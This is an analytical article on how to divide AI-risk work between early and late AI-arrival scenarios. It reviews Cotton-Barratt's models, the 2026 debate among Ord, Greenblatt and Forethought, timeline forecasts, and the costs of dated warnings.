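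Estimates of total work need the same care. Suppose the late problem is equally likely to receive 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years. The average is 50,500, but the value of an extra year depends on the average of 1 ÷ *r*, so an extra year is worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be about 1,980. Most of the value of extra late work comes from the case where the total is only 1,000. Distant totals are usually harder to predict than near ones, so a planner who compares average totals will tend to overstate the case for early work.

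The report's appendix gives a fuller model that can compare any two existential risks. It includes a constant, *c*, that the simple version leaves out. This constant is inversely proportional to the number of orders of magnitude that a problem's difficulty could span. If one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the ratio of their constants would be only 2. Early and late AI safety are similar enough that Cotton-Barratt expected a ratio close to 1. For the same reason, he dropped a term for how easily each field would grow.

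Neither version includes a term for the stakes, because both problems could cause an existential catastrophe. But the future may be worth more in one scenario than in the other, even if people avoid catastrophe in both. Forethought roughly estimates that it would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. A correction of that size could reverse a close result, though it is small compared with the disagreement over total work.

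### If returns are not logarithmic

The results of both models depend heavily on how fast marginal returns fall. If they fall as *x*<sup>−*k*</sup>, as in the earlier section on diminishing returns, the first model's result with the median estimates becomes 0.33 × 10<sup>*k*</sup>. In the second model, 1% more work no longer adds the same benefit to a small total as to a large one, and the result becomes 0.066 × 10<sup>*k*</sup>.

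| *k* | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 33 | 6.6 |

The two models give opposite results only if *k* is between about 0.5 and 1.2. Below that range, both favour late work, and above it both favour early work. The top row uses an exponent of 0.375, which the funder Open Philanthropy used in 2021 to model the returns to GiveWell's spending, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. GiveWell recommends charities that mostly work in global health, where donors can often fund more of what has already worked. Returns to research of unknown difficulty probably fall faster, and Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns to grantmaking by default.

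The first units of work may also achieve nothing, and this is more likely to matter in the early scenario because it receives less work. In the worked example, the early problem will get 1,000 researcher-years. If solving it would take at least 5,000, an extra year of work would achieve nothing, and the ratio would be zero instead of 3.3.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, allowed for something similar by assuming that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. They asked how fast a single funder should spend its money. This differs from asking which scenario to aim at, but involves the same trade-off between dates. For a hard problem and a median arrival date of 2030, they found it best to spend about 35% of the money each year until 2030. With a median of 2050, the best rate was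 about 5% to 6.5%.

Cook and Corlouer also tested whether a funder who expects AI early should bet on its arriving late because success in the near term looks out of reach. In their model, this was the better choice only occasionally. Success had to be improbable at first but much more likely after a few decades of preparation, and the risk of some other disaster had to be low. Influence over AI developers also had to stay affordable or matter little. An S-shaped curve therefore reversed the preference for early work only under fairly special conditions. The model's inputs, like Cotton-Barratt's, were largely guesses.

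### Which conclusions survive

One of the four conclusions Cotton-Barratt drew from his models was that work on early and late AI was of similar value, meaning that neither was better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity on one problem would then often be better than an ordinary opportunity on the other. This practical advice is still sound, because the two median results differ only by a factor of five, and people's opportunities can easily differ by more. The claim of similar value is less secure, since in the highest estimates early work is more than a hundred times as valuable as late work.

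He also concluded that work on late AI was useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and that people should design it with this in mind. The factor of five between the two results supports this, because it means that growth effects, relative to direct benefits, matter five times as much for late work as for early work. The conclusion still holds where a field has time to grow and present work causes the growth. It fails if newcomers join mainly because AI is advancing, since they would have come anyway.

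His best-known conclusion, that the models "weakly suggest" more focus on early scenarios, was the most tentative. With the 2015 estimates, the models barely supported it, because moderate feedback was enough to shift the balance back to late work. He also had a separate reason to favor early work, which was that he expected too few people to choose it. If AI did not come soon, a sensible estimate of 1% would look in hindsight as if it should have been close to zero, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look foolish afterwards. He acknowledged that people are also drawn to close, concrete dangers, which would lead more of them to early work.

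The probabilities behind this conclusion are out of date. The median ratio of 0.22 gave the early scenario about 18% of the two scenarios' combined probability. Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, three years before Ord's median date for transformative AI, and other forecasters expect transformative AI much sooner. If the two periods were equally probable and nothing else had changed, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour early work.

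But the case for early work also rested partly on how little attention it was getting in 2015, and that has changed. When the EA Forum republished Ord's essay in 2026, one commenter complained that people who expect AI soon now dominate the discussion more than the commenter's own credence in early AI would justify. A planner who put a 2026 probability into the formula but kept the 2015 estimates of total work would overstate how neglected early scenarios are. The border between early and late also needs to move, since a scenario that ends in 2035 no longer leaves twenty years to prepare.

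Cotton-Barratt's remaining conclusion, that better estimates of the ratios would be valuable, still holds. He hoped that sharing the main considerations would narrow the disagreement, but the only ratio his colleagues had discussed still had a tenfold range of estimates, wider than the range for nearsightedness, which they had not discussed. For his follow-up project, he planned to study nearsightedness historically by checking past predictions about what would help against coming problems. By September 2016 he also wanted the model to separate cases where one group uses AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else from cases where nobody does. That would turn his two scenarios into four, each requiring estimates of its probability and the total work done.

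## Whether early AI scenarios deserve extra effort

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models gave only weak support to extra work on early AI. The debate resumed in 2026 with new forecasts and estimates of leverage. Participants disagree about how far the division of effort should depart from the probabilities of the scenarios, and whether the answer is the same for everybody. Hardly any of them think effort should simply be proportional to those probabilities.

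In *Broad Timelines*, posted on the EA Forum in March 2026, Ord argued that people working on AI risk were probably underrating projects that take five years or more. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay in the comments but thought that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should still focus on early AI. He put the chance of fully automated AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. By full automation he means roughly that dismissing every human researcher would barely slow progress. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a post on the blog of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses the same odds and converts the time spans to dates, September 2028 and March 2031.

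By those odds, there is about an even chance that AI will take more than five years, so Greenblatt's case also rests on his view that a year of work achieves more if AI comes early.

### The case for early scenarios

Part of the case for extra effort on early scenarios, as in 2015, is that they are neglected, because later scenarios will attract more work before AI arrives. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that most of the world does not take early AI very seriously, so the few who do have unusual influence.

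Early scenarios are also more concrete. Someone preparing for AI in 2028 has a good idea of which companies and countries will build it, what techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office. Ord describes how much of this could change by 2035. A burst bubble could ruin today's leading AI companies. American export controls could push China into building a strong chip industry of its own, and China could invade Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. Techniques could change too, since the type of neural network behind today's language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. Greenblatt adds that people tend to think more clearly about near and definite events than about remote ones.

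Knowing who will be in charge is less useful if they won't listen. Delaney notes that anyone who thinks the present US administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI has a reason to focus on later scenarios, when someone else will be president. Knowing who will be in charge is therefore a stronger reason for early work for someone advising an AI company than for someone seeking a federal law.

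Greenblatt also expects most work on early AI to remain useful if AI arrives late, and expects work on late AI to help less if AI arrives early. Delaney similarly argues that a group that wrongly prepares for an early date still has time to change its plans, unlike one that wrongly prepares for a late date. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a movement or negotiating some kinds of treaty, because nobody can fit fifteen years of it into the last two.

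### Does more danger mean more leverage?

Greenblatt's remaining argument is that early AI is more dangerous, and that most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of coming early, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance of coming late, with a 10% risk. The early scenario then accounts for 15 of the 22 percentage points of total risk, even though it is less likely. Delaney calls work on such scenarios "firefighting".

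People cannot always do much to reduce a large risk. A common model of this is the logistic success curve, on which a given amount of work multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. The table shows the effect of raising the odds by a tenth.

| Chance of avoiding catastrophe without the work | With the work | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
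| 90% | 90.8% | 0.8 |

An optimist might give humanity a 50% chance if AI comes early and 90% if it comes late. On these estimates, the work achieves three times as much in the early scenario. A pessimist might put the chances at 5% and 50%, in which case the same work achieves about five times as much in the late scenario. Both believe early AI is more dangerous, but they reach opposite conclusions about which scenario deserves extra effort. Delaney calls the pessimist's strategy "playing to your outs", a card players' phrase for playing for the few cards that could still win the game.

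This is one of the main cruxes of the dispute. It depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, so better forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive won't settle it. Informed people disagree about the difficulty at least as widely as they do about the date.

Delaney finds the reasons for early work somewhat stronger overall, and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. That date is around the beginning of 2029 on Greenblatt's odds and about 2033 on Ord's. Delaney concedes that the rule is crude, since in principle people should weigh the effects of their work across all possible dates.

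### Two kinds of impact

The most careful case against a general rule in favour of early AI is the January note from Forethought, which MacAskill wrote with Mia Taylor. They set the probabilities aside and compare leverage in three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They also separate two aims that the debate often runs together:

takeover impact = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

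trajectory impact = improvement in the future if there is no takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humans. Work to prevent a takeover might make AI systems more trustworthy or easier to monitor. Work on society's trajectory might prevent a small group from using AI to stage a coup, or help a society reason well about what to do with its new powers.

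The formulas express each kind of impact as a product because the work's value also depends on something else going right. Preventing a takeover is worth little if a dictator then rules the world forever, and improving the institutions of 2050 is worth nothing if AI has taken control by then. For simplicity, the formulas assume that each piece of work serves only one of the aims.

The usual argument for putting extra effort into early AI scenarios considers only how far people can reduce the chance of takeover. The value of that reduction also depends on how good the future would be without a takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill each estimated. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that four things must go right to reach one. The table gives Taylor's estimate first, then MacAskill's. Each probability assumes that people have avoided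 takeover and the failures in the rows above.

| What must go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values to start from | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
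| They reflect well and manage to cooperate with people who want other things | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, where 1 is nearly the best possible | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's estimates imply that the future is worth 29% more if AI research becomes automated in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill's imply 54% more. If automation happens in 2035 rather than 2045, the future is worth 93% more by Taylor's figures and 58% more by MacAskill's. The 93% is probably too high, because Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than the 0.14 in the note. Using 0.16 would lower it to about 75%.

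If a person's work could cut the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, then by these ratios it would do more good in the 2027 scenario only if it cut the chance there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. These thresholds assume that the two scenarios are equally likely. If the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, they double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

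Even the doubled threshold is not very hard to meet. Someone who already works on safety at a leading AI company might well have three times as much influence over an AI built there in 2027 as over one that a different company, or a Chinese one, builds in 2035. The number of people who will work on each scenario changes the case for early work more than the value of the future does.

The argument for aiming trajectory work at later dates is that the chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher then. Taylor and MacAskill expect a slower and better-prepared transition to be safer, though they note that today's AI systems may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one, the same improvement to the future would be worth 50% more in 2045. They could not decide whether larger improvements would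 be possible if AI comes early or late. Without a strong reason to think that much larger improvements are possible in the early case, they tentatively recommend aiming trajectory work at dates such as 2045.

Greenblatt says he has the most sympathy for this objection. It holds only if much of the field's work should go towards improving the future rather than preventing takeover, and if such work has more leverage when AI comes late. He doubts both claims but is very unsure. How much to emphasize early AI therefore depends partly on how a community divides its work between the two aims.

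### How far to trust the estimates

Taylor, for example, got her numbers for concentrated power by guessing the chance that each country would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and the chance that a handful of people would then take control of that country.

| Taylor's guess | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| If so, a coup there | 22% | 10% | 7% |
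| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| If so, extreme concentration of power | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For 2027, this gives a risk of 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the previous table. For 2035, it gives about 20%. The danger from a sudden American lead falls with later dates, while the danger from China rises, so the middle date has a slightly lower total risk than the others. Someone who thinks an American government is equally likely to concentrate power, or that China is less likely to win, would get a different pattern from the same method.

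Taylor and MacAskill also differ more than their final ratios suggest. Taylor gives the people in power a 57% to 65% chance of having good enough values, depending on the date, while MacAskill gives them 14% to 20%. Because MacAskill is more pessimistic about every date, most of this difference cancels out when he compares one date with another.

Taylor describes several of her numbers as guesses whose reasoning she can't fully explain, and MacAskill had particularly little confidence in his estimates about reflection. Before the exercise, both expected the future to be more valuable the later AI came, because early scenarios seemed so chaotic. Afterwards, they thought that a slightly different model, or making the same estimates on another day, could easily rank the 2027 scenario first. They regard the two-part formula as the main contribution, which seems right because it would still be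 needed if every number changed.

### Researchers and funders

For preventing takeover, Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly beat the 30–50% threshold for early scenarios. Funders should aim closer to 2035, partly because large sums are hard to spend well at short notice. Also, if AI comes later and develops more slowly, funders may have a period in which they can pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers under human control. Every copy would be as skilled as the first, so a shortage of good applicants would not limit spending.

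Part of this difference arises because people can save money more easily than work. Money left unspent in 2027 may have grown by 2035, whereas a researcher can carry a year of work forward only partly, by training others. At the effective altruism community's past growth rate of 10% to 25% a year, its resources would be about two to six times larger after eight years. The community could therefore achieve more in total if AI comes in 2035, but an extra year of somebody's work today wouldn't necessarily achieve more in that scenario, and would probably achieve less if returns diminish. People who argue about leverage often don't say whether they mean the total or the effect of an extra year, and the case for early work is much stronger for the extra year.

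The advice for direct workers was also easier to follow in January 2026, when the 2027 scenario was nearly two years away. Someone who needed six months to become useful would have had about eighteen months of useful work ahead, compared with about six at the end of 2026.

### Slow projects

Ord argues that people who dismiss long projects usually overestimate how much value is lost when results come late. His examples include founding a research field, an organisation or a movement, doing foundational research, completing a doctorate, making a major career change, training students and rising through a government department. Many of these would achieve less than quicker work over three years but more over ten, because their benefits compound.

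Ord gives three good examples of slow projects that succeeded. He and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AI was too close, but he now meets people working on those risks who say the book inspired them. A fair estimate of what slow projects achieve would also have to include the movements and books that failed. All three examples also began when nearly everyone expected AI much later.

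Ord calculates that his next book, a five-year project, keeps four fifths of its expected value despite a one-in-five chance of coming too late. That is correct for the book alone. But if work achieves far more when AI comes early, a quicker project gains value that the book cannot, so Ord has to compare the two.

Suppose a quick project is worth 1 unit if AI comes after the five years and 3 units if it comes within them. Its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 units. The book is worth nothing if AI comes early, so it must be worth at least 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.75 units if AI comes late to match the quick project. The table shows how large the ratio of the book's value to the project's must be in the late case for the book to be the better choice.

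| Value of the quick project if AI comes within five years, compared with later | 20% chance of AI within five years | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.25 | 2 |
| Three times as much | 1.75 | 4 |
| Ten times as much | 3.5 | 11 |

In the first section's version of the example, the book was worth 100 units and the quicker project 70, so the book was about 1.4 times as good. The quicker project would be the better choice if early work achieved more than about 1.7 times as much as late work. At Ord's odds, a book three times as good as the alternative would still be the better choice if early work achieved three times as much as late work. It would not be if the chance of AI within five years were 50%, which is Greenblatt's figure for the automation of AI research.

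Ord recognises part of this. He says that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which raises the value of direct work today, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for the uncertain date. He adds that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. The table supports his guess if the difference in leverage is moderate, but if the difference is tenfold, only exceptional slow projects remain the best option.

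### A distribution of important decisions

Ord's calculation treats the arrival of AI as a deadline. Multiplier proposes focusing instead on when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out. People have probably already made some of those decisions. They will make others shortly before or after the first AI systems that could threaten human survival arrive. If they avoid that danger, they will still have to decide how to use AI's capabilities.

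On this view, the important decisions continue well after AI arrives. The post takes a rough distribution that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation and multiplies each share by a guess about leverage.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

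The post applies this to a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the student 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036, with no benefit after that. Without the leverage weights, taking a job immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points up to 2036, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the weights, the job scores 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, while the degree still scores 63.

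The job beats this degree even at multipliers well below 3. The two choices score the same when work before 2029 is worth 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years, and any higher multiplier favors the job. But a degree that doubled the student's effectiveness would score 90, the same as the job at a multiplier of 3.

The author says the multipliers may be totally wrong. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving. The post also leaves room for taking a master's degree, which is a fairly flexible investment because it remains useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research aimed specifically at late AI does worse in this framework because it is less neglected and relies on guesses about circumstances that may be quite different from today's.

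### Forecasts during 2026

The extra weight early AI deserves also depends on how likely it is, and several forecasters changed their minds about that during the year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduced the AI Futures Project's model from 33 parameters to 8 and made deliberately conservative assumptions. It extrapolated growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and still put the median date for more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032.

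Evidence from software then moved some forecasts earlier. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published predictions about AI's progress in January, but wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by February those about software engineering felt "much too conservative". In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He had watched AI systems complete software projects that would take a person months or years, by writing their own tests and improving the program until it passed. Most AI research doesn't allow this, because the experiments are expensive or interpreting them takes judgement, and he thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly.

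The forecasts below are for different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. "Parity" means that a company would do better to dismiss everyone working on AI research than to go back to using AI from 2020. Parity is easier to reach than full automation.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | February 2026 | More than 99% automation of AI research | Median late 2032 |
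| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | About 20% within five years; median 2038 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by September 2028; 50% by March 2031 |
| Cotra, as Redwood Research reports | April 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2031 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AI able to replace a company's whole research staff | 50% before 2029 |
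| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo had been the most confident of the November group that AI would come early, so the whole group had become more confident of this than he was three months before. The change rested on an uncertain estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

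The contrary evidence comes from other companies. Naam found that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the popular extrapolations predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. Both findings could be true if Anthropic is moving faster than its competitors, or if AI speeds up research considerably while still failing at most long tasks.

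No single one of these forecasts should determine how effort is divided. Greenblatt said that his numbers were unstable and that he had moved towards later dates in the week before publishing, simply by thinking more. His April forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down, and the November forecast assumes that nobody slows it down much.

The November news strengthens Greenblatt's case less than it might appear to. If the 2027 scenario is now twice as likely as the 2035 one, the threshold from Forethought's estimates falls from 1.29–1.54 to about 0.65–0.77, so work aimed at 2027 can achieve somewhat less and still be the better choice. But a newcomer who needs six months to get started has lost two thirds of the useful time they had in January, and that loss of leverage may outweigh the gain in probability. An experienced researcher has lost only about half, so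 for them the gain may well be larger than the loss.

### Is the community already betting on early AI?

Ord sees many more pleas for work on very early AI scenarios than on late ones, so he worries that specialists in AI risk may already be betting on early AI rather than only hedging against it. He says he isn't sure, because it is hard to see the whole portfolio.

A community can talk constantly about early AI and still do much of its work as if there were plenty of time. People call for what they think is missing, so many calls for work on early AI scenarios could mean that the community is doing too little of it. Some of Ord's readers thought so. One argued that the field puts too much effort into making AI safe and too little into delaying it, although early AI would leave less time to finish the safety research. The same reader had seen almost no research on AI's other problems that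 explained how to solve them if AI came soon.

Delaney suggests analysing how much effort currently goes to each scenario. Multiplier doesn't count this effort, but its author isn't sure that the field's current division is far from the weighted one, which puts 44% on the period before 2029.

But that 44% would be a poor target for the community's total work, because the multiplier of 3 already includes neglectedness. It measures the value of an extra year of work given what others are doing, so it falls as people move to early scenarios. Suppose the multiplier combines a factor of 2 for neglectedness with a factor of 1.5 for early work being more concrete, and the low weight for the years after 2036 combines a half for neglectedness with two thirds for concreteness. With logarithmic returns, the best split of total work then depends only on decision importance and concreteness, and the period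 before 2029 gets about 24%.

On those assumptions, a community with 40% of its work on the period before 2029 would be overinvested in early AI, even though that share is below Multiplier's 44%. A community with only 10% there should send most of its newcomers to early work until the share approaches 24%.

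## What effort is worth if a different future arrives

Most of the calculations so far gave work no value outside the scenario it was planned for, but much of it is useful in others too. A method for monitoring AI systems developed with 2028 in mind may still help in 2040. Other work does damage if a different scenario arrives, for example by wasting the public's trust. A planner can allow for both by estimating what each project would be worth in every scenario.

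Suppose a danger has a 30% chance of coming early and a 70% chance of coming late, and three projects would cost the same. They are technical research for the early scenario, field-building (recruiting and training people who will mostly be useful later), and a public warning that names an early date. The values in the table are invented.

| Project | Worth if early | Worth if late | Expected value in its own scenario only | Expected value across both |
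|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 10 | 4 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Field-building | 2 | 12 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Warning that names a date | 14 | −6 | 4.2 | 0 |

Across both scenarios, the technical research has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. The warning has an expected value of zero, because its expected harm in the late scenario cancels its expected benefit in the early one. A planner who counted only the scenario each project is meant for would instead prefer the warning, by 4.2 to 3.

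Field-building is the best of the three if the chance of the early scenario is below 50%. Technical research is best between 50% and about 71%, and the warning is best above that.

### How carry-over changes the mix

Suppose the planner drops the warning and divides 100 units of effort between research and field-building. The numbers in the table now measure how much useful work each unit of effort produces in each scenario, and value grows with the logarithm of the total useful work.

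| Chance of the early scenario | Best share for research if nothing carries over | Best share with carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 27.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% |

When the early scenario has a 10% probability, field-building already gives some protection in it, and the planner does better not to add separate work for it. At 80%, technical research covers the late scenario well enough. Carry-over therefore weakens the case for separate work on unlikely scenarios, though it hardly changes the mix of work at 30%.

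Greenblatt expects most early work to stay useful, but the changes that Ord thinks possible by 2035 suggest that less of it would. In his Forethought essay, Ord advises anyone who takes late scenarios seriously to be less keen on plans that depend on details of today's world, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. A group that softens its position to win over this year's officials may gain a lot if AI comes early, but if it comes late, those officials will have left and the group will still have to explain the compromise.

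Technical research can do harm too, if it makes AI systems more capable and so brings the danger closer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how a regulator might divide developers' computing power, treats these side effects as important because they change which divisions the regulator can choose. In the table above, a strong enough side effect would lower the research project's value in both columns.

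### Warnings that name a date

Cotton-Barratt gave an example of how work for one scenario can hurt another. If AI were imminent, it might seem right to tell everyone that it will definitely arrive in five years, though he doubted that it would be. But if AI actually takes 25 years, then after 15 years many people will say they have heard this before and stop listening, just when AI is ten years away and their help would matter. He therefore wanted people to check that a project aimed at one scenario would not be bad for the others.

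Ord worries about how people interpret dates. Academics may hope that people take a named year as the median of a forecast, but he writes that most take it as the date when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. As with *AI 2027*, the complaints can fall on a whole community, including people who never endorsed the date. If AI takes until 2035, Ord thinks people working on its risks may have lost much of their influence because their ideas seem discredited. That influence would be most useful then, because mass unemployment could have made the public far more willing to regulate AI.

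The opposing view is that only vivid, near-term warnings move people, and that a careful forecast nobody notices protects the forecaster's reputation but achieves nothing else. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) gives this view some support. It reviewed predictions of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did, so the public heard less from them.

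Attention doesn't necessarily lead to action, though. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some American adults that transformative AI would put people out of work, giving different groups the dates 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change when they expected the losses or how much they supported government responses such as retraining. A survey using one short text about jobs is a weak test of a long campaign about catastrophe, particularly one aimed at officials, but it is evidence that an early date alone isn't enough to change what people want from their government.

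The evidence on credibility is thinner. Rode and Fischbeck point out that apocalyptic forecasts have only a record of failure. They also suggest that by trying to appear unanimous, climate scientists may make the danger seem more serious but lose credibility. Neither point measures how much trust a group loses after the date it predicted has passed.

The history of AI suggests that this loss of reputation need not be permanent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers directed and checked. It cites an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Governments and investors still took AI seriously once the systems improved.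 People who warn of a danger too soon may regain their reputation when the danger becomes visible, but by then there may be little time left to act.

The −6 in the table is therefore a guess, but the case against the warning does not depend on it. Even if a failed warning did no harm, the warning project would be worth only 4.2, less than either of the other projects. With the harm included, the warning would have to be worth more than 44 units in the early scenario to beat field-building. People who favour dated warnings at these odds have to believe that a warning achieves several times as much as anything else they could do, or that other work achieves very little until someone has issued a warning.

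Warnings that give a date for AI's arrival can also change when it arrives. Sarma and colleagues describe how forecasts that AI is close attract money and talent to the companies building it, which may speed them up. Moore's Law similarly began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a schedule that firms felt they had to keep. If the world would be 100 units worse off with early AI than with late AI, a warning that raised the chance of early AI by one percentage point would do one unit of harm on average, in addition to any loss of trust.

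A warning can be urgent without naming a date. "There is a real chance of this within five years, and we are not ready" remains true if the five years pass quietly. Suppose this qualified wording halves the warning's benefit in the early scenario from 14 to 7 but removes the harm in the late one. At a 30% chance of early AI, the qualified warning is worth 2.1 units, while the dated one is worth zero. The qualified warning is better as long as the chance of early AI is below about 46%. Campaigners can also ask for rules that take effect when AI systems show a particular dangerous ability, so the rules do not depend on anyone's forecast.

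### Keeping the ability to switch

A planner who expects to have better information later may gain by keeping resources that can serve either scenario. Option value is the extra worth of being able to wait for that information before deciding.

Suppose a planner has $100 million and the danger again has a 30% chance of coming early. Each million dollars spent now brings one unit of benefit if it goes toward the scenario that occurs, and none otherwise. The planner could instead hold the money for a few years, until there is some evidence of which scenario is coming. Waiting leaves less time to use the money, so each million would bring only 0.5 units in the early scenario and 0.9 in the late one.

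| Plan | Benefit if early | Benefit if late | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on early now | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Spend everything on late now | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Wait for a signal that is always right | 50 | 90 | 78 |
| Wait for a signal that is right 90% of the time | 45 | 81 | 70.2 |
| Wait for a signal that is right 80% of the time | 0 | 90 | 63 |

Without any signal, a planner who waited would spend everything on the late scenario and get 63 units, 7 fewer than by spending now. A perfect signal adds 15, which makes waiting worthwhile. At 90% accuracy, waiting is barely better than spending the money now. At 80%, the signal is useless. Even if it pointed to the early scenario and raised that scenario's probability to 63%, money spent on the late scenario would still do slightly more good, because delay reduces its value less. The planner would therefore ignore the signal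 and lose 7 units by waiting.

The case for holding money therefore depends on both how uncertain the planner is now and how soon good information will come. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events are upon us, which would leave little time to use the answer. If returns diminish, the planner can also fund the best opportunities in each scenario now and hold the rest of the money.

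Money is the easiest resource to move, but somebody has to be able to use it. Trained people can also move if their skills are general enough. Someone who understands how governments regulate technology can work on a law for 2028 or for 2045, while an expert on one AI design may have to start again if companies abandon it. Suppose the planner in the example could spend the $100 million now on training versatile people, which would be worth 75 units in either scenario. Waiting would be better only if the signal was right more than 96% of the time.

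An institution can also change its subject, though usually more slowly than its staff can. Influence is harder to transfer. An adviser whom one company trusts can use that trust whether AI comes in 2028 or 2035, but the adviser's influence will be worth little if a competitor builds the AI.

### Which work to do first

Flexible resources were central to Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He argued that nearsightedness is a reason to delay specific research, but that several kinds of work are worth more when done early.

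One kind of work that is more valuable at the start is what Ord called course setting, which means working out a better direction for a community. A community heading in the wrong direction loses more the longer it continues. Ord's example is a movement training specialists in one particular risk when it should be training people who could work on several.

Self-improvement covers anything that makes a person or an organisation permanently more capable with little upkeep. A degree is worth more at 25 than at 55, because there are more years to use it. One of the most valuable improvements an organisation can make is to lower its risk of collapse.

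Investing money or recruiting people early can increase the amount of work done later. Ord estimated that invested money could buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. He thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, because some recruits would recruit others. He expected this growth to level off once the movement had reached the people easiest to interest. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

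Ord's remaining reason for starting early was serial depth. Research may need a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. Builders similarly can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor until they have finished the ninth, however many workers they hire. Ord was least sure about this reason because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

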